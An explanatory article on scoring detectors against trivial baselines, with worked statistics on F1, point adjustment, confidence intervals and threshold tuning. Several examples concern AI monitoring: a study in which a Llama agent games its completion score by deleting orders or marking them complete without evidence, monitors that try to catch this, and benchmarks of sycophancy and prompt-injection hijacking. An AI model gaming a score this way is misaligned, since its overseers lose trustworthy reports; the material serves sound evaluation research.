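A detector that declines to answer in some cases needs its own reference score, computed on the cases it answered. Deshmukh and colleagues leave unanswered pictures out of a detector's scores. One model, Nemotron, answered for 94 pictures. Judging from its scores, these were 73 fakes and all 21 authentic pictures. Always-fake gets an F1 of 0.874 on those 94, slightly less than on the full set. The difference is negligible here, but it could be large for a detector that skips most of the difficult cases.

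### Test sets with no negatives

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models find more flaws in a function when they also see the code that calls it or that it calls. They tested four models only on vulnerable functions from real projects, so no model could raise a false alarm and precision was always 1.

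F1 then depends only on recall, t, and equals 2t / (1 + t). The highest overall score was 0.993, for Gemini 3 Flash, which called 402 of 408 functions vulnerable. The best score on C functions alone was 0.997. Always-detect gets 1.000 in both cases, so no model could have beaten it. A coin flip averages about 0.67. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.701 when it also saw the functions that the target calls, having detected 128 of 237, or 54%.

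Lira and colleagues write that their data has no negatives, so precision is 1 by construction, accuracy equals recall, and false alarms can't be measured. They also warn against using the results to predict performance on a balanced set. These are the right caveats, but someone who reads only the abstract will see an F1 of at least 0.978 for Gemini 3 Flash on C and won't learn that answering "vulnerable" every time would score 1.

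The missing negatives also weaken the study's main comparison. On the same 237 functions, GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 0.738 to 0.540 when the researchers added the called functions to the prompt. They suggest that the extra code acts as noise. But the model may have become less likely to label any function vulnerable. Its false alarms would then have fallen too, and the change might even be an improvement. Including safe functions in the test set would distinguish between the two explanations. The source dataset contains each function's code before and after its repair, so the researchers could have used the repaired versions as negatives, though a few might still have had other flaws.

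In one part of the study, the researchers asked each model to explain its verdict and scored the explanations by hand for a sample of 251 functions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got full marks for both correctness and completeness on 235 of them (93.6%). Always-detect could not match this result, because it labels every function vulnerable without examining it and so cannot name the type of flaw and its location. However, only one person did the scoring, and the sample still doesn't show what the models would have claimed to find in safe code.

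### Reference scores for 31 benchmarks

In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) report always-detect's F1 beside their detector's for every benchmark. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. The researchers tested it on 44 benchmarks of misbehaviour by AI systems, such as flattering a user's mistaken beliefs or obeying an instruction an attacker has hidden in a document. For 31 of the benchmarks with enough cases of each class, they asked a general yes/no question and flagged a case if Jev gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.5.

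Jev's median F1 over the 31 benchmarks is 0.706, and always-detect's is 0.568. The gap varies widely between benchmarks. On a benchmark of reward hacking in open-ended tasks, Jev scored 0.889 and always-detect scored 0.286. On eight benchmarks, Jev did no better than always-detect.

| Benchmark | Positives / cases | Jev's AUROC | Jev's F1 | Always-detect's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT (flattery) | 134 / 255 | 0.957 | 0.646 | 0.689 |
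| SycophancyEval, answers | 123 / 150 | 0.540 | 0.640 | 0.901 |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 119 / 300 | 0.970 | 0.429 | 0.568 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 137 / 300 | 0.953 | 0.095 | 0.627 |
| LLM-AggreFact, multi-turn | 139 / 148 | 0.617 | 0.841 | 0.969 |
| PrivacyLens | 50 / 110 | 0.792 | 0.597 | 0.625 |
| Reference letters | 30 / 43 | 0.678 | 0.125 | 0.822 |
| Workplace scenes | 37 / 44 | 0.886 | 0.318 | 0.914 |

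AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every positive above every negative, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

The eight benchmarks have different problems. Jev ranks the cases very well on ELEPHANT and both Tensor Trust benchmarks, but too few of its probabilities reach 0.5. In the hijacking test, its F1 of 0.095 means that it caught at most 15 of the 137 successful attacks. When the researchers chose the threshold on one half of the cases and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves, its F1 rose to 0.928 on that test and 0.890 on ELEPHANT. Discarding Jev because of its F1 at 0.5 would have been a mistake on both benchmarks.

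On SycophancyEval's answers, the new threshold also raised F1, from 0.640 to 0.901, but always-detect gets 0.901 there too. The detector's AUROC is 0.540, which is close to guessing, and tuning such a detector for F1 can be expected to push it towards always-detect. The benchmark's labels are part of the problem. Guo and colleagues found that the labels record whether the model's answer was wrong, not whether it had shifted towards the user's view.

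Several of the other benchmarks have very few negatives. LLM-AggreFact has 9 in 148 cases, so even a detector with no false alarms would have to catch at least 131 of the 139 positives to score higher than always-detect. Workplace scenes has 7 negatives in 44 cases, and a detector with no false alarms could miss at most 5 of the 37 positives and still score higher. Scoring lower than always-detect on such a set is weak evidence against a detector, and the few negatives also make any estimate of its false-alarm rate very uncertain.

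Guo and colleagues exclude from their medians any benchmark with fewer than five cases in either class. This removes six benchmarks, including one with 60 positives and no negatives, on which always-detect has a perfect F1. They keep three benchmarks, including LLM-AggreFact, in which more than 90% of cases belong to one class, and recommend judging these by AUROC instead of F1.

A narrow lead over always-detect doesn't show that a detector works, either. On the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, Jev scores 0.832 and always-detect scores 0.826, but Jev's AUROC is 0.231, which means it usually gave higher scores to negatives than to positives. The benchmark's labels are also faulty because they depend on how accurately the AI system carried out the attacker's task.

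### A classifier that flags almost nothing

Detectors can also behave almost like never-detect, particularly when positives are rare. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) trained a classifier to recognise 14 findings in chest X-rays and tested it on 12,000 images. The most common finding was present in 17.5% of the images and the rarest in 0.2%. It was a small student project, with images only 64 pixels wide and a short training run, and they say that the result is not a working detector.

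The classifier's average AUROC was 0.729, and it ranked images better than chance for every finding. But at a threshold of 0.5, it never flagged 11 of the 14 findings. For example, its AUROC for an enlarged heart was 0.830, but it flagged none of the about 320 images that showed one.

The model had learned something about all 14 findings, but most are so rare that even a suspicious image seldom gets a probability above 0.5. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy recommend choosing a separate threshold for each finding, which seems right. For calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so it should be well below 0.5 for a finding that is rare and difficult to see.

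How bad this looks depends on the measure:

| Measure, averaged over the 14 findings | Classifier | Trivial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.948 (calculated) | 0.948, never-detect (calculated) |
| F1 | 0.031 | 0.096, always-detect (calculated) |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0453 | 0.0472, always giving the base rate (printed) |

The classifier's accuracy looks excellent, but it matches never-detect's to three decimal places. Never-detect has an F1 of 0, and always-detect's F1 is about three times the classifier's. The classifier has a higher F1 than always-detect only for fluid around the lungs (effusion), at 0.23 compared with 0.22.

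The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so a perfect score is 0. The classifier scored 0.045. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy calculated that a predictor which ignores the image and always gives the finding's base rate would score 0.047, so what the classifier learned from the images improved the score by about 4%. They report this reference score and a similar one for ranking quality, and argue that papers should always do so. They don't report one for F1, but readers can calculate it from the base rates in their table.

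### Useful detectors that score below always-detect

A detector with a lower F1 than always-detect may still be worth using. TruthScan's F1 in the VendorBench results is 0.523, far below the 0.883 for always-fake, and GLM-5.2's is 0.830. But TruthScan flagged 28 of the 79 fakes and none of the authentic pictures. For a newspaper that wants to reject some fakes automatically and have an editor look at everything else, it would be useful, while GLM-5.2 and always-fake would reject every authentic picture. Six of the 36 detectors raised no false alarms on this set, and all six have an F1 below 0.53, though one of them is DeCLIP, which flagged nothing at all. (With only 21 authentic pictures, their true false-alarm rates may well be above zero.)

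TruthScan's low F1 is mostly due to the vendor's default threshold. Its AUROC is 0.923, which suggests that a lower threshold would catch many more fakes while adding a few false alarms.

Low recall can be acceptable in a detector that works alongside others. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking whether a scientist trained a neural network as claimed. Repeating the training doesn't settle this, because two honest runs end up with different weights. SciCheck instead applies two checks and rejects a run that fails either. A statistical judge compares measurements recorded during training with those from the verifier's own run. A spot-check then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares the results with saved copies.

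The judge can miss a lot of cheating. One form of cheating flips the sign of some of the updates that the network learns from. Flipping with severity s multiplies the statistic that the judge relies on most by (1 − 2s)², which is a drop of 84% at a severity of 0.3 but only 36% at 0.1. The judge and every other statistical detector that the researchers tried scored invented runs that copy genuine measurements as no more suspicious than honest ones. The researchers set the judge's thresholds to reject at most 5% of honest runs.

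Suppose that 250 of 1,000 submitted runs are dishonest, and that such a judge rejects 50 of these along with 30 of the 750 honest runs. Its F1 is 100 / 330, or 0.30, while rejecting every run would score 0.40. But rejecting every run would make the system useless, because it would throw out all 750 honest ones. If the spot-check then caught 180 of the remaining 200 dishonest runs without rejecting any more honest ones, the two checks together would have an F1 of 0.90.

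In a system like this, each check can catch what the other misses but can't undo the other's false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate matters more for each check than high recall. Nguyen and colleagues report that the complete system had an F1 between 0.906 and 0.976 on three kinds of small network and rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. They credit most of that accuracy to the spot-check.

When a detector loses to always-detect on F1, it helps to compare its detection rate with its false-alarm rate before discarding it. TruthScan has a detection rate of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, and the imagined judge has rates of 20% and 4%, so both tell the classes apart to some extent. GLM-5.2 has rates of 90% and 100%, so it did slightly worse than random guessing on these pictures.

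### Point adjustment, a scoring rule that rewards guessing

Some detectors monitor a continuous series of measurements, such as the load on a server, and classify each point in time as normal or anomalous. Anomalies in such data usually span several consecutive points, called a segment. Many studies therefore apply a rule called point adjustment before they calculate F1. If the detector flags at least one point in an anomalous segment, the rule counts every point in that segment as flagged. False alarms outside the segments still count one point at a time.

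Point adjustment is based on a sensible idea, that an engineer needs only one alert to start investigating an outage, but it gives far too much credit for a lucky guess. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 points in a series are anomalous, in 100 segments of 100 points each. A detector that flags 5% of all points at random will flag about 500 anomalous points and 4,500 normal ones. Without point adjustment, its F1 is 1,000 / 15,000, or about 0.07.

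The random detector has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance of flagging none of the 100 points in a segment. With point adjustment, it therefore gets credit for about 99.4% of the segments, or 9,941 points. It still raises 4,500 false alarms, so its F1 is 19,882 / 24,441, or 0.81. A detector that found 60 of the 100 segments and raised no false alarms would score only 0.75.

| Share of points flagged at random | F1 without adjustment | With adjustment, segments of 10 points | With adjustment, segments of 100 points |
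|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 100% (always-detect) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Flagging everything is the best strategy for a detector that ignores the data, but only when scores are not point-adjusted. After point adjustment, sparse random flags score much better. The proof by Pries and colleagues doesn't apply to adjusted scores, because point adjustment depends on which points are neighbours. Random flags do even better when segments are long, because each extra point is another chance of a lucky hit.

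Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random suspicion scores could rival the best published detectors under point adjustment. They proposed a stricter version that credits a detector with the whole segment only if it flags more than a chosen percentage of the segment's points.

The stricter rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a cut-off of 20%, a detector that flags 5% of points at random almost never reaches the cut-off in a segment of 100 points, so its F1 falls back to about 0.07. But a detector that flags 25% at random passes the cut-off in about 85% of the segments and scores 0.43, more than twice the score of always-detect.

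A study that uses either version of point adjustment therefore needs a row for random flagging as well as rows for always-detect and never-detect. The random detector should get the same adjustment as the real one and flag points at the rate that maximizes its score. In the series above, that rate is about 3% under the ordinary rule, so a new detector would have to beat 0.86 rather than 0.18.

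## Small test sets and how far a detector's lead can be trusted

The monitor in the opening example beat always-detect on F1 by 0.0007. If it had flagged one more of the 30 clean transcripts, its F1 would have been 0.819, below always-detect's 0.824. Another sample of 100 transcripts from the same company could easily have reversed the order.

A confidence interval gives a range for the true value of a score. A method for 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the detection rate, the width of the interval depends on the number of positives rather than the total number of cases, because only positives can be caught or missed. For the false-alarm rate, it depends on the number of negatives. With 14 positives, a test set of 1,000 cases measures the detection rate no better than a test set of 28.

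### Intervals for detection rates and false-alarm rates

The textbook interval for an observed rate p in n cases is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), which assumes the rate would follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve over repeated samples. For a monitor that catches 13 of 14 exploits, this gives 0.79 to 1.06, even though a rate cannot exceed 1. For a monitor with no false alarms, the interval has zero width, as if it were certain that false alarms never happen.

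Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using this interval on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve for large samples.) They simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions with known accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They accept the normal interval for sets of thousands, but the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and work at any size.

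One alternative is the Wilson interval. For x flagged cases out of n, its limits are

(x + z²/2 ± z√(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The midpoint is roughly the rate one would get after adding two flagged and two unflagged cases to the data, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1.

The more conservative Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's. If a detector flags x of n cases, the lower limit is the rate at which the probability of x or more flags is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the probability of x or fewer is 2.5%. When the detector flags all n cases, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), and when it flags none, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

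| Result | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 14 positives caught | 0.78 to 1.00 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| 13 of 14 positives caught | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.66 to 1.00 |
| 0 of 9 negatives flagged | 0.00 to 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| 0 of 35 negatives flagged | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| 1 of 35 negatives flagged | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

A detector that catches all 14 exploits in a test set could still miss one in five exploits overall, and one that correctly passes all 9 negatives could still flag nearly a third of negatives overall.

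When a detector makes no errors in n cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n for its error rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no errors is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. This limit is usually a little lower than that of the two-sided intervals above, because the rule puts the whole 5% on one side and they put 2.5% on each. TruthScan flagged none of the 21 authentic pictures in VendorBench, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/21, or 14%. The alignment benchmarks with 7 to 27 negatives are too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 10%, even if it raises no false alarms.

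### Reward-hacking monitors tested on 14 exploit attempts

Kezendirane (2026) tested whether monitors can tell cheating from honest mistakes in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An AI agent had to match orders with delivery records, and it could see a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it had marked complete. It could raise this score without doing the work by removing orders from the report or marking them complete without evidence. Replaying the agent's actions showed which episodes contained such an attempt.

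The agent, Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model from Meta), produced 14 episodes with exploit attempts, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Kezendirane left out two more episodes in which the agent tried a different exploit and failed. The monitors were the same Llama model and a more capable Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One prompt defined manipulation as exactly the two known actions, and another defined it as any action that raises the score without real progress.

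With 14 positives in 58 episodes, always-detect has an F1 of 28 / 72, or 0.39.

| Monitor and prompt | Attempts caught | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | F1 | 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, two actions | 13/14 | 20/35 | 4/9 | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.67 |
| Llama 8B, effect | 4/14 | 0/35 | 0/8 | 0.44 | 0.21 to 0.71 |
| Gemini, two actions | 6/14 | 1/35 | 0/9 | 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
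| Gemini, effect | 9/14 | 1/35 | 0/9 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Always-detect | 14/14 | 35/35 | 9/9 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.54 |

(Llama gave one invalid answer with the effect prompt, which leaves 8 successes in that row. Always-detect's F1 on the remaining 57 episodes is still 0.39.)

The F1 intervals use a method that Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) recommend for small test sets in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*. It starts from the ratio TP / (TP + FP + FN), which Gilbert proposed in 1884. This ratio is a proportion, so it has a Wilson interval with n = TP + FP + FN. If R is a limit of that interval, 2R / (1 + R) is the matching limit for F1. For Gemini with the effect prompt, the ratio is 9/15 and its interval is 0.36 to 0.80, which converts to an F1 interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

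True negatives don't narrow the interval around F1. Lam and colleagues give the example of a classifier that looked for suggestions among 833 posts from a software forum. It had 77 true positives, 44 false positives, 10 false negatives and 702 true negatives. Its F1 was 0.74, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.80. The interval is as wide as one from a sample of 131 posts because F1 leaves out the 702 true negatives.

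Nine honest successes are also too few to show whether the monitor flags failures more often than successes. Llama with the two-action prompt flagged 57% of the failures and 44% of the successes, but the interval for 4 out of 9 is 0.19 to 0.73, so it could be flagging successes just as often. To find out, Kezendirane ran a larger study with 300 episodes from a smaller agent. The monitor flagged 48% of the 162 honest failures and 35% of the 113 honest successes. This study measured false alarms much more precisely than the original, but it measured detection much less precisely because the agent rarely cheated. There were only 4 exploit attempts, and even a monitor that caught all 4 could have a true detection rate as low as 0.40.

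### Comparing a detector with always-detect on the same cases

With the two-action prompt, Llama clearly beats always-detect, even though its F1 intervals for both prompts include always-detect's 0.39. Always-detect's F1 also depends on how many exploits happen to be in the sample, and a sample with more exploits tends to raise both Llama's score and always-detect's. The comparison should therefore use the interval for the difference between the two scores.

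Accuracy is an average over cases, so one can subtract one detector's result from the other's on each case and calculate an interval for the average difference. F1 can't be broken down this way, because the effect of one more false alarm depends on the other verdicts. Lam and colleagues cover only single F1 scores and leave differences between two scores on the same test set to future work.

The usual solution is the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the old one:

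1. Draw 58 episodes at random from the 58, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the monitor's F1 and always-detect's F1 on the drawn episodes, and subtract.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the researchers chose the class sizes themselves, they should draw positives and negatives separately. Always-detect's F1 then stays constant.

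The table below compares two ways of calculating an interval for the lead. Its limits come from a normal approximation to the bootstrap, so they are rough for samples this small.

| Detector | Lead over always-detect | Interval if the scores varied independently | Interval on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, two actions | 0.12 | −0.10 to 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Llama 8B, effect | 0.05 | −0.27 to 0.37 | −0.27 to 0.37 |
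| Gemini, effect | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.60 | 0.13 to 0.59 |
| Monitor in the opening example | 0.001 | −0.09 to 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.03 |

Comparing a detector with always-detect on the same cases makes the most difference when the detector flags a lot, because the two scores then rise and fall together. Llama with the two-action prompt has a small but fairly secure lead. It stays ahead more than 99% of the time when the episodes are redrawn within each class, compared with only about 60% for Llama with the effect prompt.

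A secure lead doesn't make a monitor useful. With the two-action prompt, for example, Llama flagged more than half of the honest episodes. With the effect prompt, its lead is uncertain, but all four of its flags were correct. Four episodes picked at random would all be exploits about one time in 400, so that monitor probably has some ability to recognise exploits, despite its low detection rate.

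The same principle applies to two real detectors. With the effect prompt, the intervals for the detection rate overlap, at 0.12 to 0.55 for Llama and 0.39 to 0.84 for Gemini. But Kezendirane reports that Gemini caught all four exploits that Llama caught and five more. If the monitors were equally good, each of the five exploits that only one monitor caught would be equally likely to have been caught by either, and the same monitor would catch all five one time in 16. This is decent evidence that Gemini is better, but five episodes are too few to be conclusive.

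The bootstrap can understate uncertainty on small test sets. Llama with the effect prompt raised no false alarms, so no resample can contain one, and the bootstrap treats its false-alarm rate as exactly zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow on small samples. They recommend a Bayesian method instead. It adds 1 to each of the four counts and draws many plausible sets of true shares from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1). Each draw gives an F1 for the detector and, from the share of positives, an F1 for always-detect, so the method can also estimate the uncertainty in the detector's lead over always-detect.

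The simulations somewhat favoured this method because they drew the true shares from the same distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tested cases where that assumption was wrong, and the Bayesian intervals were generally no worse than the normal ones. Still, adding 1 to each count matters when positives are very rare. In the study with 4 exploit attempts and 275 honest episodes, it would raise the base rate from 1.4% to 2.1%.

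### Several cases from one source

All the intervals so far assume that the cases are independent. Ten transcripts of an agent attempting the same task are not independent, because a monitor that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the others. A test set with such transcripts contains less information than one with the same number of independent cases.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated by changing details, such as the numbers, in templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between samples. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true accuracy only 51% of the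 time.

A formula from survey research, the design effect, gives a rough correction. If each source supplies m cases, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar the results from one source are, from 0 (no more similar than any others) to 1 (identical). Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so the factor is 7.7 and 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. For software-repair tasks from the same code repository, ρ was only 0.04. Suppose that 44 honest transcripts come from 11 tasks with 4 transcripts each and that ρ is 0.5. The factor is 2.5, so they are worth about 18 independent transcripts. With no false alarms, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 17% instead of 7%.

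A bootstrap should therefore resample whole sources, keeping all the cases from each one together. Kezendirane did this for the ranking scores by resampling the scenarios behind the episodes. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole templates raised the share of intervals that contained the true value from 51% to 85% with 10 templates, and from 69% to 93% with 20. But the method fails when there are very few sources. On software tasks from two repositories, its intervals contained the true value 53% of the time. With a single repository they never did, because every resample was identical.

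Kezendirane also tested the monitors on an exploit that no prompt mentioned, in which the agent completes extra orders to raise its percentage. Given the log of the agent's actions, Llama with the two-action prompt flagged all 25 of these episodes (Wilson interval 0.87 to 1.00). But one script produced all 25, so the interval applies to that script and not to unfamiliar exploits in general. Another reason for caution is that all 25 of Llama's explanations falsely claimed that the agent had removed orders from the report.

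### Choosing the threshold or the prompt on the test set

Picking the threshold with the highest F1 on the test set gives the detector an unfair advantage. One available threshold flags everything, so even a bad detector scores at least as high as always-detect.

Suppose a detector gives random suspicion scores to 14 positives and 44 negatives. If the lowest score belongs to a negative, a threshold just above it removes one false alarm and raises F1 above always-detect's. The lowest score belongs to a negative 44 times in 58, so if the threshold is set using each test set's own scores, a useless detector can beat always-detect on at least about 76% of such test sets.

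The size of the lead is easiest to calculate on a tiny set. Three positives and three negatives can be ranked in 20 ways, and always-detect has an F1 of 0.67. If the researcher picks the best threshold for each ranking, the average F1 is 0.75, and the detector beats always-detect in 11 of the 20 rankings. A bootstrap that keeps the chosen threshold doesn't remove this bias, because it resamples the same cases used to choose the threshold.

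Choosing between prompts has the same effect. Suppose that each of ten useless prompts makes a monitor flag a random 29 of the 58 episodes. Each prompt has an 18% chance of beating always-detect. If their results are independent, the best of the ten has an 86% chance of beating it.

The simplest protection is to fix the threshold and the prompt in advance. Kezendirane published a plan before each study that set the threshold at 0.5 and named one prompt and one form of evidence as the main test. Gemini caught 9 of the 14 exploits in its main test and between 6 and 11 across the four combinations tried, so choosing the best combination afterwards would have made it look better. Early trials suggested that flagging from a checklist would cause fewer false alarms than using the suspicion score, but the main study did not confirm this.

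Researchers who need to tune a threshold can do so on separate cases, or on one half of the data and then the other, as Guo and colleagues did with Jev. Cross-validation extends this idea by dividing the data into several parts, or folds, and testing the detector on each fold after training it on the rest. Any tuning must happen within the training portion. *Extraction of Pharmacokinetic Evidence of Drug-drug Interactions from the Literature* (2014) describes a nested version, in which the researchers chose the settings by running another round of cross-validation inside each training portion, because choosing them on the test folds would have biased the results.

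### Averaging F1 over folds or small subsets

Cross-validation produces a set of verdicts for each fold, and the F1 score can depend heavily on how researchers combine them. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz (2010) tested a text classifier in four folds on 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive. The F1 scores for the folds were 1.00, 0.89, 0.38 and 0.50, which average 0.69. Averaging precision and recall across the folds before calculating F1 gives 0.73. Adding up the counts from all the folds gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and 1 false negative, for an F1 of 0.58.

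The best way to estimate F1 from cross-validation is to add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives across folds, then calculate F1 once from the totals. Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times for a classifier with a known F1 of 0.80, and only this method gave an almost unbiased estimate. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave results that were too low, especially with few positives, because a fold in which the classifier flags nothing scores 0. Some software skips such folds, which makes the results too high.

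The average therefore favours detectors that flag too much, and always-detect benefits most because it flags something in every fold. Suppose each of ten folds has one positive and two negatives, and a detector catches 4 of the 10 positives with no false alarms.

| Method | Detector's F1 | Always-detect's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the counts | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Average over subsets, with 0 where nothing is flagged | 0.40 | 0.50 |
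| Average over subsets, skipping those where nothing is flagged | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The same verdicts can score below always-detect, score slightly above it or look perfect. This also applies to averages over tasks, topics or types of exploit when each group has only a few positives. Averaging the reference score in the same way doesn't fix the problem, as the middle row shows.

### How many negatives it takes to show a false-alarm rate below 1%

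By the rule of three, a detector with no false alarms needs about 300 negatives to show that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. The exact number is 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. (The upper limit of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval falls below 1% only at 368.)

A good detector may still raise a false alarm or two. With 299 negatives, a detector whose true false-alarm rate is 0.5% has only a 22% chance of raising none, so it would usually fail the test despite meeting the requirement. A larger test set can allow some false alarms.

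| False alarms allowed | Negatives needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | over 99% | 57% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | over 99% | about 82% |

The researchers have to choose the row before the test. If they start with 299 negatives and add more after each false alarm, a detector with a false-alarm rate above 1% gets several chances to pass.

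These figures also assume independent cases. If the negatives come in groups of four transcripts per task and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, and even a detector with no false alarms would need about 750 negatives.

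## Choosing scores that give no credit for flagging everything or nothing

Always-detect's F1 changes with the base rate, but on several other scores always-detect and never-detect both get the same fixed value on every test set, which makes it easier to spot a detector that ignores its input.

### Six scores on the 100 transcripts

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the specificity, (t + 1 − f) / 2. Always-detect has a detection rate of 1 and a specificity of 0, and never-detect has the reverse, so both score 0.5. Flagging a random share of the cases also scores 0.5 on average.

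Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, t − f. Always-detect and never-detect both score 0, since their rates are 1 − 1 and 0 − 0. W. J. Youden proposed J for medical tests in 1950, but Peirce had published the same skill score in 1884 in response to Finley's forecasts. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two scores always rank detectors in the same order.

Cohen's kappa compares a detector's accuracy with the accuracy expected from flagging the same number of cases at random:

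kappa = (accuracy − expected accuracy) / (1 − expected accuracy)

Flagging 95 of the 100 transcripts at random gives an average accuracy of 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68. The monitor's accuracy is 0.71, so its kappa is (0.71 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.094. Always-detect and never-detect each have a kappa of 0 because their actual accuracy equals their expected accuracy.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the verdicts and the correct answers when both are coded as 1 or 0:

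MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. Always-detect produces no true or false negatives, and never-detect produces no true or false positives, so the formula gives 0/0 for both. Software usually sets this to 0, which is sensible because flagging at random, at any rate between these two extremes, scores 0 on average.

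AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. It equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counted as half, so a detector that gives every case the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. Always-detect and never-detect are both such detectors, with the threshold below the shared score for always-detect and above it for never-detect.

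The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead. A detector that gives every case the same score can only flag all cases or none. Flagging all of them gives a precision of π, so the area under the curve is π. Unlike the other five reference scores, this one changes with the test set.

The monitor and Finley gave only yes/no verdicts, which the table treats as scores of 1 and 0.

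| Score | Monitor | Finley | Always-detect and never-detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.536 | 0.761 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | 0.071 | 0.523 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.094 | 0.355 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.150 | 0.377 | 0 (by convention) |
| AUROC | 0.536 | 0.761 | 0.5 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.715 | 0.162 | 0.700 for the transcripts, 0.018 for the tornadoes |

The first five scores all put the monitor close to the blind detectors and Finley well above them. Precision-recall area reverses the order, as F1 did.

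Some programs can also inflate the area under the precision-recall curve by adding a starting point at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, then joining the points with straight lines. A detector that gives all 100 transcripts the same score then gets (1 + π) / 2, or 0.85, instead of 0.70. The table uses average precision, which adds up the precision at each step in recall and avoids the problem.

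Two very different detectors can still get the same score. Suppose a second monitor flags only five of the 100 transcripts, and all five contain violations. Its J is 5/70, or 0.071, its balanced accuracy is 0.536 and its MCC is 0.150, the same as for the monitor that flags 95. The monitor that flags 95 would leave reviewers with almost as much reading as before, while the second would miss 65 of the 70 violations.

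### Two repairs to F1

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, keep precision and recall but rescale them so that π becomes 0 and 1 stays 1:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

Recall gain has the same form, and F1 gain is the average of precision gain and recall gain. Always-detect has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1, so its F1 gain is 0.5 at every base rate. The monitor has a precision gain of 0.074 and a recall gain of 0.931, so its F1 gain is 0.502.

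The area under the curve of precision gain against recall gain has a reference score of 0, because a detector with no information has a precision of π at every recall. Flach and Kull relate this area to a detector's expected F1 and show experimentally that the ordinary precision-recall area can easily favour the model with the lower expected F1.

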